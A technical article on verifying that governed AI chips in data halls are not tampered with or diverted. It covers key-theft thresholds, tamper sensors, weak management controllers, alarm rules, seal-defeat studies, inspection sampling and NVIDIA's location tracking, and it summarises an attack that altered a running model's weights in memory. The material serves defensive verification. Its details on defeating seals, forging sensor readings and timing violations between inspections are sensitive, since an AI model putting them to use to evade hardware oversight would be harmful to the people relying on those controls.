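| Design | Smallest sets of thefts that defeat all three layers | Number of thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Host signs everything | Host key | 1 |
| Each layer signs, with one firmware signer and one registrar | Firmware key, or registry key | 1 |
| Each layer signs, with 2 of 3 firmware signers and 2 of 3 registrars | Two firmware keys, or two registry keys | 2 |
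| Each layer signs, with 3 of 5 firmware signers and 3 of 5 registrars | Three firmware keys, three registry keys, or the GPU, enclosure and hall keys | 3 |

Giving each layer its own key achieved nothing until the designer also split the authorities above those keys. Adding more signers after that wouldn't raise the number of keys an attacker must steal to compromise one GPU beyond three, because the attacker could steal the three device keys instead.

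Thefts should be counted by the number of separate break-ins they require, not by the number of keys taken. If the hall device shares a server enclosure with the controller, one intrusion may yield both of their keys. If three registrars rent storage from the same company, one bribe may be enough to compromise all three. On the other hand, if an enclosure erases its key when opened, the attacker has to get the key without triggering the erasure, which may be much harder than stealing an ordinary key.

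The number of machines also matters. Suppose an owner wants to free 10,000 GPUs in 2,500 servers in one hall. The owner could steal 12,501 device keys (10,000 from GPUs, 2,500 from enclosures and one from the hall device) or only three registry keys. For this attacker, requiring a fourth or fifth signature does raise the minimum number of thefts, and money spent on protecting the registrars probably buys more security than money spent on a stronger package.

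The licence key needs a graph of its own, because a thief who can license any chip has no need to fake a report.

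## Place sensors so that one fault does not blind every layer

Separate keys let the verifier identify which device sent a report, but they can't correct a report that is wrong because a sensor missed an intrusion or had lost power. Sensors therefore also need to measure different things and send their readings to the verifier by different routes.

### What each sensor measures and misses

Most experience with tamper sensors comes from hardware security modules, small sealed computers that guard cryptographic keys. Many have a conductive mesh around the circuit board. In the simplest kind, a controller passes a small current through the mesh and measures its resistance, which rises if somebody cuts a track and drops if two tracks touch. Other meshes measure capacitance, the ability of neighbouring tracks to store charge between them. A metal tool can change the capacitance without breaking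 anything, so these meshes can detect subtler intrusions, but moisture and heat also affect them. Neither kind protects a gap in the mesh, such as the opening for a cooling pipe.

For decades, a battery kept the mesh's monitor running while the device was off. Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, credit the battery with allowing instant detection, but argue that a monitor running on so little power can't make very sensitive measurements. The battery also adds weight and complicates storage and shipping. They prefer enclosures that produce their own keys. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, which describes such a cover, adds that battery-backed enclosures need specialised manufacturing equipment. An AI server has plenty of power while it runs, so it could measure its enclosure finely then and use a coarser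 battery-powered check during an outage, but an attacker would then try to cut the mains first.

| Sensor | Reacts to | Misses | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | Cut, touching or displaced tracks | Gaps in the mesh | Ageing, moisture, heat |
| Radio | Changes inside a metal case | Places the signal barely reaches | Fans, temperature |
| Light | A case opened in a lit room | Work in the dark | Light through air vents |
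| Temperature | Unusual heating or cooling | Tampering at normal temperatures | Cooling faults |
| Voltage | A disturbed power supply | Very brief disturbances | Faults in the building's supply |
| Power meter | Missing or idle chips | Small changes in a large load | Ordinary changes in workload |
| Door contact | An opened door | Entry through a wall or panel | Loose doors, repairs |
| Camera | Visible people and movement | Work inside a closed cabinet | Staff doing their jobs |

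The scale of the boundary affects which sensors are useful. A power meter on a 72-GPU rack could easily show that somebody had switched off the whole rack, but one missing GPU changes the GPUs' total draw by only 1.4%, far less than an ordinary change in workload. A door contact reports every visit to the hall, including the hundreds that technicians make for repairs, so its reports are useful mainly when the verifier can compare them with a list of approved visits.

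Hardware security modules differ in how much they rely on one kind of sensor. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021) compares a module behind Amazon's key-management service with IBM's 4767 module. Amazon's has a hard metal case with a removable cover and a switch that triggers key erasure. IBM's has a mesh plus voltage and temperature sensors, and holds a higher rating under the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. The switch is cheap and survives repairs, but an attacker who gets in without lifting the cover may never trip it.

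### Radio measurements inside a server

A mesh is hard to extend to a whole server, and technicians can't reseal it after opening it. Staat and colleagues tested radio as an alternative by putting two antennas inside a metal server case and measuring how the signal between them varied over a wide range of frequencies. The signal reflects off the surfaces inside, so a new object changes the measurement. The system compares each measurement with a reference taken when the case was known to be intact, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. After a repair, a trusted technician can record a new reference.

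In the main experiment, a robot repeatedly lowered a metal needle, 1 millimetre thick, 40 millimetres into a running server through holes drilled beforehand. Over ten days, the processors alternated between idling and full load. With the threshold just high enough to avoid any false alarm, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips that cost less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

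These rates apply only to the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The needle could reach 170 positions, and at many of those outside this part it hardly changed the signal. Coverage was also poor near the walls of the case, which probably leaves the underside of the main circuit board exposed. More antennas might help where the needle hardly changed the signal, but fixing the coverage near the walls may require a redesign.

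The lack of false alarms is limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same ten days of data. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, ten days without a false alarm on one server would be compatible with a rate as high as about 110 a year, at 95% confidence.

Moving fans cause much of the difficulty. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, studied the effect of a fan in a desktop computer. They used a thinner needle at 250 positions and a much narrower range of frequencies, which would interfere less with other radio users. They also added a panel of 64 small reflectors, each with two settings, and tuned it until the fan barely affected the measurement.

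| Test | Untampered readings that raised an alarm | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, higher threshold, tuned panel | 0% | 23% |

Without the tuned panel, stopping the false alarms meant missing three-quarters of the needles. With the panel, the sensor missed 23%, about the same as with the fan off. That is still poor for a sensor that works alone, although the radio detected every needle in a separate test with the full range of frequencies.

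An attacker with a copy of the machine could learn how an intrusion changes the signal, then transmit another signal to cancel the change. Random panel settings make this harder as long as they stay secret. At the most favourable frequencies, fewer than 10% of the intrusions escaped detection this way. A designer of governed hardware should assume that the attacker has a copy, because the owner of a large fleet has thousands of identical machines to practise on.

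Both experiments used a single ordinary-sized computer. A sealed rack of GPUs has more moving parts and much larger swings in heat, so its designers would have to measure detection and false alarm rates again.

### What the readings pass through

Sensors that detect different things, such as a mesh, a radio and a thermometer, may still send all their readings through one chip. Nearly every business server has a *baseboard management controller*, which TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) describes as a small computer with its own firmware, operating system and network address. Administrators use it to check the hardware and update firmware remotely, even when the server is off. This makes it a convenient place to connect tamper sensors.

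The baseboard management controller is a common weak point. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security team found 18 flaws in controller firmware and built nine working attacks. NVIDIA warns that one compromised controller can give an intruder lasting, hidden access to an entire fleet.

Researchers at the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen further flaws in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. The flaws affected controllers from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others, and scans found 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet. In September, runZero's *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) described critical flaws in versions of OpenBMC, open-source management software, including a way to bypass its authentication.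 Buying servers from two manufacturers may not make the layers' reports independent, because both may use the same management software.

A check at startup doesn't solve this, because an attacker could alter a model after it has loaded. The firmware security company Eclypsium worked with NVIDIA to show how in research published in October 2026. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that management processors are among the components that control a running model's state. The software on disk can pass every check while a privileged component changes the copy in memory. Eclypsium calls the difference between the two an "integrity gap" (International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026).

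In one demonstration, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. 何 reported in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (2026) that the attack took less than a minute and users saw no sign of it. Eclypsium used NVIDIA's platform but said that other hardware faced the same problem. NVIDIA replied that strong memory-access protections block this route. In Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, Garland (2026) says that traditional security controls can fail to detect such a compromise.

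The research concerned model weights, and the published accounts describe no attack on tamper sensors. But sensor readings also sit in a computer's memory before it sends them. An attacker who takes over the management controller after startup could replace the readings from the mesh, the radio and the rack door with normal values. NVIDIA's memory protections would help only if they also covered the controller that reports the readings.

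If each enclosure signs its own readings, the management controller can still carry them. It could delay or discard the readings but not forge them. Other shared parts need similar treatment.

| Shared part | What one fault can do | How to separate the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Switch off all the sensors | Separate circuits, with a battery in each enclosure |
| Clock | Make old readings look recent and logs disagree | Fresh random numbers and a counter in every message |
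| Management controller | Alter or hide every reading | Signatures made inside each enclosure |
| Network | Block all the reports | A separate route for at least one layer |
| Monitoring room | Prevent a response to any alarm | Copies sent directly to the verifier |
| Operator | Dismiss a real alarm | Review by someone from another organisation |

Separating everything would be expensive, so a designer can start with the parts that an owner controls. If the package reports through the ordinary network, the rack could report through a line that the verifier installed, and the hall's cameras could record to storage that the verifier holds. An owner who cuts one route would still leave evidence on another.

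### "All OK" messages and silence

An attacker who can't forge a report may simply block it, which is why Petrie and Aarne propose regular "all OK" signals. One exchange could work as follows:

1. The verifier sends the enclosure a fresh random number, as in attestation.
2. The enclosure's controller tests its sensors, for example by changing the current through the mesh slightly and confirming that the reading changes too.
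3. It signs a message that contains the random number, the sensor readings, a counter that rises by one each time, and any alarms since the last message.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the random number and the counter.

The counter reveals missing messages, and the list of past alarms means that a cut cable delays alarm reports but does not erase them. Without the sensor test, the message would show only that the controller was running, even if the mesh had stopped working months earlier.

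Messages also get lost without any tampering. Suppose a hall has 2,778 sensors, each sends one message a minute, and the network loses one message in a thousand. The verifier should receive about 4 million messages a day and will miss about 4,000, far too many to treat each loss as an alarm. If the verifier waits for three consecutive losses from the same sensor, and losses are independent, it will raise a false alarm about once in 250 days, but with a three-minute delay in detection. Losses are often not independent, however. A network switch that restarts for five minutes cuts off every sensor behind it.

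The verifier should treat each silent layer as unknown until it gets new evidence, even when a large outage looks like a network fault. If it ignored large outages, an attacker would be safer silencing a whole row of racks than silencing one. Stored readings from a battery-powered controller may be enough evidence if they cover the whole outage. Otherwise, somebody has to inspect the rack, or the verifier has to rely on another layer that kept reporting.

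A stricter rule should apply when monitoring inside the enclosure stops. Staat and colleagues treat even a brief loss of power to the monitor as a loss of integrity, because someone could have altered the monitor while it was off. They also let radio jamming trigger the tamper response, so an attacker gains nothing by jamming. An enclosure that can no longer read its own sensors should therefore erase its keys. Losing contact with the verifier should not be enough to trigger erasure, because anyone could then disable every chip in the hall by cutting its network cable.

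### Choosing when to raise an alarm

Large fleets turn rare false alarms into a daily problem. A hall with 1,389 racks of 72 GPUs each would hold just over 100,000 GPUs. For illustration, each rack has two sensors that err independently, and each sensor detects 90% of intrusions and gives one false alarm a year.

If either sensor can raise the alarm, an intruder goes undetected only when both miss, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The 2,778 sensors also produce 2,778 false alarms a year, or 7.6 a day.

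If both sensors must react on the same day, detection falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The chance that both sensors on a given rack give a false alarm on a given day is (1/365)², so across 1,389 racks this happens about once every 96 days.

If 5% of each sensor's false alarms come from shared power faults, where a voltage disturbance trips both sensors in the rack, joint false alarms rise from about 4 a year to 73, or one every five days. These alarms would probably arrive in clusters, since one circuit feeds many racks. The last column below assumes one real intrusion attempt a year.

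| Alarm rule | Intrusions detected | False alarms in the hall | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor | 99% | 7.6 a day | 0.04% |
| Both on the same day | 81% | One in 96 days | 18% |
| Both, with 5% shared power faults | 81% | One in 5 days | 1% |

Power faults can also hide intrusions. If a shared fault disables both sensors in a rack 2% of the time, detection under the first rule drops from 99% to 97%, so missed intrusions triple. This assumes the attacker arrives at a random time. An attacker who can cause the fault, or who knows which racks are affected, faces no working sensor. Treating a lost sensor signal as a warning fixes this, but every power fault then needs an investigation.

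Whether an alarm should need one sensor or both depends on what it triggers. If it permanently disabled the rack, at the earlier hypothetical price of $2.88 million, letting either sensor trigger it would cost $8 billion a year, twice the value of all the GPUs in the hall. Requiring both would cost about $11 million a year without the shared fault and $210 million with it. Sending someone to look is much cheaper, since 7.6 alarms a day at 20 minutes per visit take about two and a half hours. It is sensible to let either sensor prompt a check by a person or a camera, and to require both for an irreversible response.

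If the response requires both sensors to trip within a day, a patient attacker could evade it by tripping one on Monday and the other on Thursday. Shortening the period to an hour would reduce coincident false alarms to about one every six years, but would make this evasion easier. If one sensor fails, the rule can't trigger the response, so the working sensor should be able to trigger it alone until somebody repairs the other. For secrets that a thief could copy in minutes, even the automatic response may have to rely on one sensor, and the designer would need a sensor with far fewer false alarms.

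### How the layers failed at Y-12

An intrusion at the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee shows the risk of relying on people to confirm what sensors detect. Y-12 processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons, and planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Early on 28 July that year, three trespassers cut through three fences and reached the building that holds the site's highly enriched uranium, where they defaced the exterior and beat on the wall with a hammer. The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) explains why so many protections failed to stop them.

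On paper, the site had several layers: fences with intrusion sensors, cameras to show what had caused an alarm, armed guards inside and outside the building, patrols, and the building itself.

| Protection | Condition that night |
|---|---|
| Fence alarms | Worked, but guards didn't respond properly |
| Fixed camera covering the breach | Out of service for about six months |
| Another security device | Sent a feed, but an important feature had failed |
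| Movable camera | Showed the trespassers, but its operator missed them |
| Guards inside | One silenced an alarm without looking outside |
| Patrols | Fewer than before, with no nightly interior patrol |
| Extra barrier by the building | Dropped from the plans during construction |
| Building | Trespassers reached its outer wall |

The alarms went off, but the fixed camera was broken, so guards had to find the cause by other means. The site called such substitutes compensatory measures, and typically sent an officer to look. This made the same guards the backup for one failed device after another. A senior official told the inspectors that heavy use of these measures, together with false alarms, may have made the guards complacent. When they heard the hammering, they assumed it was maintenance workers, who often turned up at night without warning. The first officer to arrive by car didn't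 notice the trespassers until they walked up and surrendered.

False alarms and broken cameras therefore reinforced each other. With a working camera, an operator can dismiss a false alarm in seconds and recognise a real one. Without one, a guard has to check every alarm in person and usually finds nothing. In the terms of the hall example, Y-12 needed two sensors to agree, and the second was often a guard who expected to see nothing. With invented figures, if the fence detects 90% of intruders and the guard recognises only 30% of those, the combined detection rate is 27%.

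Managers could have foreseen this from the daily list of degraded equipment they received, but nobody worked out the combined effect of the outages on any one area. One contractor ran the equipment and another supplied the guards, who often learned that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it. Routine tests checked whether a device sent a feed, but not whether its other features worked. At least one officer said the failed feature would have exposed the trespassers before they cut the innermost fence. A review two months earlier had rated intruder detection highly, but it had examined only the alarm system.

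Y-12 also ranked its cameras below "critical" equipment, so repairs could wait. The Energy Department required work on critical equipment to start within 24 hours. Pantex, another US nuclear weapons plant, classed its cameras as critical, and Y-12 did the same within a day after the intrusion.

An AI data hall would need a live map of sensor outages by rack and by layer, shown to both the guards and the verifier at the start of each shift. If the camera over a row of racks fails, the operator could stop all repair visits to that row until the camera works again. Posting a guard there is a reasonable substitute for a few hours, if that guard isn't already covering for a broken door contact on the next row.

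## Schedule seals, inspections and repairs

Between inspections, sensors monitor the boundaries, but only an inspection can confirm that the seals, enclosures and chips are still the ones the verifier approved. The verifier has to decide what to inspect, how many items to check and when to visit. It also needs a way to tell intrusions from repairs, since both open the same boundaries.

### What an inspector checks

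| Check | Scale | What it can reveal | When it adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh signature from the chip | Package | A fake or substituted chip | The signature comes from a chip elsewhere |
| Surface of the package, compared with photographs | Package | An opened or replaced package | The owner supplied the photographs |
| Seal number and condition | Server or rack | An opened or swapped seal | The owner can replace both the seal and the record of its number |
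| Enclosure's record of openings | Server or rack | An opening that left the seal looking intact | An intruder has taken over the controller |
| Floor plan | Hall | A rack that is extra, missing or in the wrong place | The inspector only counts cabinets |
| Camera footage | Hall | A visit that nobody declared | The owner chose which recordings to hand over |

Two checks support each other when the owner would have to defeat them separately. If a rack's seal looks intact but the enclosure's record shows an opening in March, an inspector who checked only the seal would miss the opening. Comparing a serial-number sticker with the owner's inventory is not an independent check, since the owner can change both. The defendants in the US smuggling case allegedly counted on inspectors making that comparison.

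The owner can relay a chip's signature from another building. To rule this out, an inspector could disconnect a rack from every outside network, plug in their own device and use it to have the chips sign fresh random numbers. Unless the rack contains a hidden radio link, only the chips inside it can produce those signatures. The test interrupts the rack's work, so the inspector would probably use it on a sample of racks.

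Camera footage takes the longest to check. Fifty cameras record 438,000 hours a year, more than anyone can watch. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has authorised deep-learning software to review surveillance images at seven nuclear facilities in Canada, and reports that it substantially reduces inspectors' review time. In a data hall, similar software could pick out every visit to a rack, and the inspector could then look for visits that are not on the list of approved repairs.

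### How easily people defeat seals

A team led by Roger Johnston ran the most extensive public tests of seals, at two US government laboratories, first Los Alamos and later Argonne. The team defines *defeating* a seal as opening it and then closing it again, using the original or a counterfeit, without the inspector noticing. Ripping a seal off doesn't count, because the inspector will see that it is gone.

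Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, studied 94 kinds of seal and learned how to defeat all of them. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, followed with a more thorough assessment. By 2010 the team had examined 244 designs, and Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, gave these results:

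| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Time to devise it | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Marginal cost of an attack | $0.62 | $0.09 |

The attack times are for one person using low-tech methods. The seals varied in price by a factor of 10,000, and 19% of them played a role in nuclear safeguards. Across 393 attacks, each extra dollar in a seal's price was associated with only about a quarter of a second more work for the attacker. Los Alamos National Laboratory had earlier announced much the same finding, when the team's attack times ranged from three seconds to two hours.

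If each of a hall's 1,389 racks had one seal of average quality, one person could open and reseal them all in about 32 hours with $860 of materials. Both *F* and *c* in the cost formula *F* + *n* × *c* would then be close to zero, so the number of racks would add little protection.

These figures show how quickly somebody can defeat a seal, but not how often a real inspector would notice. Johnston and Garcia, in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, grade each defeat by the inspection it survives:

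1. the usual inspection
2. an unusually careful look at the outside
3. a careful look at the inside as well
4. the best available forensic techniques

They put about 15% of 289 defeats, on 198 designs, in the fourth grade, but conceded that nobody can prove these defeats undetectable. Sponsors rarely paid for blind trials and usually accepted a demonstration instead.

The trials that did happen may have understated how well attacks work in practice. Managers tended to send their best inspectors, who knew that an attack was coming. Sponsors sometimes gave testers a single sample and asked for it back undamaged. A determined owner would not have these limits, because attackers can often get hundreds of samples to practise on. In one test at a 2006 symposium, 71 tamper-detection experts examined packaging that a student had tampered with by simple means, and they did no better than guessing.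 That test used tamper-evident packaging, so it isn't direct evidence about security seals, but it raises doubts about any scheme that relies on experts to spot tampering by eye.

Johnston and Warner think most of the attacks have simple, inexpensive countermeasures, if inspectors know a seal's weaknesses and get hands-on training. They also propose an *anti-evidence seal*. An ordinary seal stores evidence of an opening, and an attacker can hide that evidence. An anti-evidence seal instead stores a secret when the inspector installs it and erases the secret when somebody opens it, so an attacker would need to restore information that no longer exists. One version used about $6 of parts. These seals work like the key-erasing enclosures around chips and have the same problems.

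### Seals in nuclear safeguards

IAEA inspectors verified 27,900 seals in 2021. Since the 1960s, the agency's standard seal has been a small copper and brass cup that closes over the ends of a wire loop. Markings inside the cup identify the seal. According to Smartt's *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)*, the agency can verify the seal's identity only at its headquarters, after an inspector has removed it.

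A newer seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, is gradually replacing the cup. It needs no tools, battery or maintenance. Patterns etched into its parts make it hard to copy, and the inspector checks it on the spot with a handheld reader and reference photographs. The reader also records who attached and checked each seal, where and when. On-the-spot checks would suit a data hall, because the inspector could learn of a problem while still beside the rack.

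White, Parada and colleagues (2024), in *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, recommend periodically replacing both individual seals and seal designs, because an attacker has more time to plan the longer either stays in use. The metal cup design had been in use for over 45 years. Their own prototype, developed at Sandia National Laboratories, turns black when air gets in. Of the 83 they assembled, one darkened when first exposed to air and four more when the researchers inserted the wire. These faults are tolerable, because the installer can fit another seal immediately. Slower darkening is worse, because after three or four months at room temperature the seals could look dark enough for an inspector to suspect tampering. At 55°C, they darkened noticeably within four days. The air behind GPU racks can be hot, so a seal that works in a nuclear storage facility may need new tests before anyone uses it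 in a data center.

The IAEA also uses electronic seals, and at five facilities it has installed laser curtains that detect anyone entering a storage area, as an alternative to sealing each cask of nuclear material. A laser curtain around a row of racks would react to every repair, whereas a cask may stay shut for years. The agency reports that its cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems exceed 99.9% availability, meaning that they failed in fewer than one in a thousand uses. This figure doesn't measure how hard the seals are to fool.

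### How many chips to check

An inspector can't examine every chip in a large hall. A standard approximation from nuclear safeguards gives the number to choose at random:

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*))

Here *N* is the number of chips, *d* is the number that the owner has altered, and *b* is the verifier's acceptable chance of missing all the altered chips. If the inspector picks *n* chips, each altered chip escapes inspection with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, and all *d* escape with probability roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting that equal to *b* and solving for *n* gives the formula.

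The numbers below are for a hall of 100,000 chips and a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip (*b* = 0.05).

| Altered chips | Checks needed if each check always works | Checks needed if each notices half of alterations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 600 |
| 100 | 2,950 | 5,900 |
| 10 | 25,900 | 51,800 |
| 1 | 95,000 | Impossible |

The last entry is impossible because examining every chip would find a single alteration only half the time. Before choosing a sample size, the verifier therefore has to decide how small a violation it needs to catch. Three hundred checks are enough if the owner would gain little from altering fewer than 1,000 chips.

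Doubling the sample makes up for weak checks only when the misses are random. If an inspection method never reveals one kind of alteration, a well-informed owner will use that kind, and no number of checks with that method will find it. Some of the money for a larger sample may be better spent on examining a few chips in a laboratory.

An owner might also concentrate the alterations in a few racks. A thousand altered chips would fill 14 of the 1,389 racks, and the same formula shows that an inspector needs to check about 270 racks to have a 95% chance of including one of them. This takes no more work than before, because 300 chips chosen at random would already come from about 270 racks. Inspectors who examine whole racks to save time are much less likely to find the alterations. Five full racks hold 360 chips, more than the random sample, but the chance that any of the five is among the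 altered 14 is only 5%.

Large samples also produce false accusations. If an inspector wrongly suspects 1% of untouched chips, checking 300 of them will produce three false suspicions on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. Johnston and Garcia observe that a false accusation is about as bad as a missed attack in most uses of seals. A treaty partner would surely agree, so the first suspicious result should lead to a second test of a different kind on the same chip.

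The owner must not be able to predict the sample. Random selection is harder than it sounds, and IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists tools for random inspection planning and random sampling among the capabilities for which the agency still wants outside support. An inspector could draw the rack numbers after entering the hall. If the owner suspects the inspector of choosing racks to spy on particular work, each side can contribute a secret number and combine the two to make the draw.

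### When to visit

Suppose the verifier can inspect each layer only once a year. It could inspect all three on the same day, or the hall in January, the servers in May and the packages in September. The table gives the time from a breach until an inspector sees a mark, assuming the inspector always recognises it. The averages are for a breach at a random moment.

| Layers that the breach marks | All layers on one day: longest wait (average) | Staggered: longest wait (average) |
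|---|---|---|
| All three | 12 months (6) | 4 months (2) |
| Two | 12 months (6) | 8 months (3.3) |
| One | 12 months (6) | 12 months (6) |

Inspecting every layer on the same visit is another common cause of failure, because the day after the visit is the safest day to attack all of them. Staggering the visits cuts the longest wait before an inspection can find the damage to four months, but only if the attacker leaves marks at every layer. An attacker who hides the damage at two layers still has up to a year before the third is inspected. Staggering also requires three trips instead of one.

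The advantage of joint visits is that inspectors can compare the layers. If the package and rack inspections are months apart, an owner could show the same good chips both times in different racks. An owner with two halls could also move good chips between them ahead of the inspectors. A verifier could stagger most of its visits and occasionally inspect every layer in every hall on the same day.

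The right interval between inspections depends on how much an owner could do between them. The Daily Herald reports that, under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month, because it is a short technical step from weapons material. For AI chips, the interval should depend on how long a forbidden training run takes. Meta published the interruptions from a 54-day period of Llama 3 training, and a period of that length would fit twice into a four-month gap between inspections.

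Fixed dates also help an owner whose violation leaves no lasting mark. If visits come exactly every four months, an owner can start the day after one, work for a month and have three months left to clean up. If the verifier instead makes an average of three visits a year on random dates, a month-long violation has a 22% chance of coinciding with one. But random dates sometimes leave long gaps, with a 5% chance of no visit in a given year. Drawing one random date within each four-month period prevents that, though after each visit the owner knows there won't be another until the next period. One or two extra surprise visits a year would remove that certainty.

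Inspectors may not be able to come at all. The IAEA says remote monitoring, cameras and seals played a vital role at nuclear sites where inspectors' physical access had been affected, particularly in Ukraine. A schedule for governed chips needs a similar fallback, such as more frequent signed reports from the enclosures. It also needs a date after which the verifier stops renewing licences if no inspector has been allowed in.

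### Inspectors and advance notice

Sending the same inspectors to every layer creates another shared weakness, because one bribe or one bad habit can affect all the results. Two inspectors who each notice half of all tampering will together notice 75% if their misses are unrelated, but only 50% if they had the same training and overlook the same signs. Using separate teams for the package, the server and the hall reduces this risk, but someone still has to compare their records to catch problems such as one chip appearing in two racks.

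Inspectors who come from abroad need visas and escorts, so some notice is hard to avoid. At the average speed in the Los Alamos and Argonne tests, four people could reseal all 1,389 racks in one working day. If the seals are ordinary ones, a day's warning is therefore enough for an owner to close everything that was open. The verifier can reduce this risk by announcing which hall it will inspect but not which racks. It can also demand a signature from every chip and a counter reading from every enclosure at the moment it gives notice. The inspectors then compare these with what they find, and the counters should show whether any enclosure was opened in between, provided that the owner hasn't taken over the controllers.

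### Repairs as planned openings

Repairs give the owner's staff a legitimate reason to break seals. An owner who exaggerated the yearly failure rate by half a percentage point could secretly remove 500 chips a year from a hall of 100,000. At the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run, a hall with that many GPUs would have about 54 interruptions a day, but that run used an older generation of machines, and many interruptions ended without anybody opening a server. A verifier should therefore ask for the hall's current repair log and compare it with the manufacturer's warranty records, which the owner can't easily alter.

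Suppose that 2% of GPUs need replacing each year. That means 2,000 repairs, or about five a day, spread over 1,389 racks. If each rack is one sealed enclosure and failures are random, only 24% of racks stay closed for the whole year. If each four-GPU tray has its own enclosure, 92% of trays stay closed, even though technicians open the racks around them. This is a reason to seal trays rather than racks, separate from how well either enclosure resists attack.

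The spare GPUs that Petrie and Aarne suggest would reduce the number of openings further. With two spares in every rack and a repair visit every four months, about 54 racks a year would run out of spares before the next visit and need an unplanned opening. The spares would make up 2.8% of the hall's GPUs and cost $111 million at the earlier hypothetical price of $40,000 each. This is an expensive way to avoid openings, but it makes more sense where each opening needs a foreign inspector.

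Nuclear safeguards face a similar problem with frequent openings. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) describes Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel, where transport casks will be sealed before shipment and unsealed on arrival, about once a day for decades. Requiring an IAEA inspector for every seal would strain the agency's resources, so there is interest in seals that the state's own operators could handle reliably.

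A repair in a governed hall could follow these steps:

1. The owner reports the fault and asks to open a particular rack. The verifier checks that the machine's own records show the fault, then approves a time and a list of parts.
2. Before anyone touches the rack, the operator confirms that the camera covering it works.
3. Two people go in. One is the technician, and the other works for the verifier or an organisation that it trusts. They check the old seal before they cut it, and keep it for later examination.
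4. The technician replaces only the listed parts. Both people record the identity of each chip that leaves and each that goes in.
5. The removed chip goes into a sealed container that the verifier controls. It stays on the inventory until the verifier has seen it destroyed or the manufacturer has confirmed its return.
6. Every chip in the rack signs a fresh random number, and the enclosure's sensors record a new reference measurement.
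7. The second person fits a new seal, photographs it and sends its number to the verifier before leaving.

The fifth step matters because some failed chips still hold working keys, and a thief who intercepts one outside the hall only has to defeat the chip's package.

The verifier may not have enough staff to attend five repairs a day. If it attends only some of them, the owner's technicians will behave properly at those and misuse the others. It is better to let them do most repairs on camera and then reopen a random sample of the repaired racks. With 2,000 repairs a year, the sampling formula shows that the verifier would have to recheck about 280 to have a 95% chance of catching an owner who misused 20 of them. It should also keep sampling racks that had no repairs, or the owner will alter chips in those racks instead.

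### NVIDIA's location software and site checks

NVIDIA now combines remote checks with site visits. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds (specialist companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The free software tracks where GPUs are, monitors their health and uses cryptography to check their integrity. NVIDIA says it already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the company will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to make sure that products remain where they are permitted to be.

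NVIDIA's location-tracking software began as an opt-in service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* that the US Department of Commerce now uses the software's records in its audits. NVIDIA has given no start date for the requirement.

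The software estimates location partly from delays in a server's communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A quick reply proves that whatever sent it is nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Light in an optical fibre covers that distance in roughly 0.16 milliseconds, so even small network delays make the result less precise.

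In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who worked with other researchers at the same centre to compare five ways of checking where chips are. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four of their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

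That comparison concerns smuggling, and the case for inspections is stronger for tampering. A chip that moves from the hall to a laboratory across town stays within the 20 miles. If someone extracts its key, any computer near the declared site can answer in its place, so the location check depends on the chip's package staying closed. The software also runs on machines the customer controls. Its integrity check may detect altered firmware, but it would not detect a broken seal or a hole in an enclosure unless sensors there reported to it.

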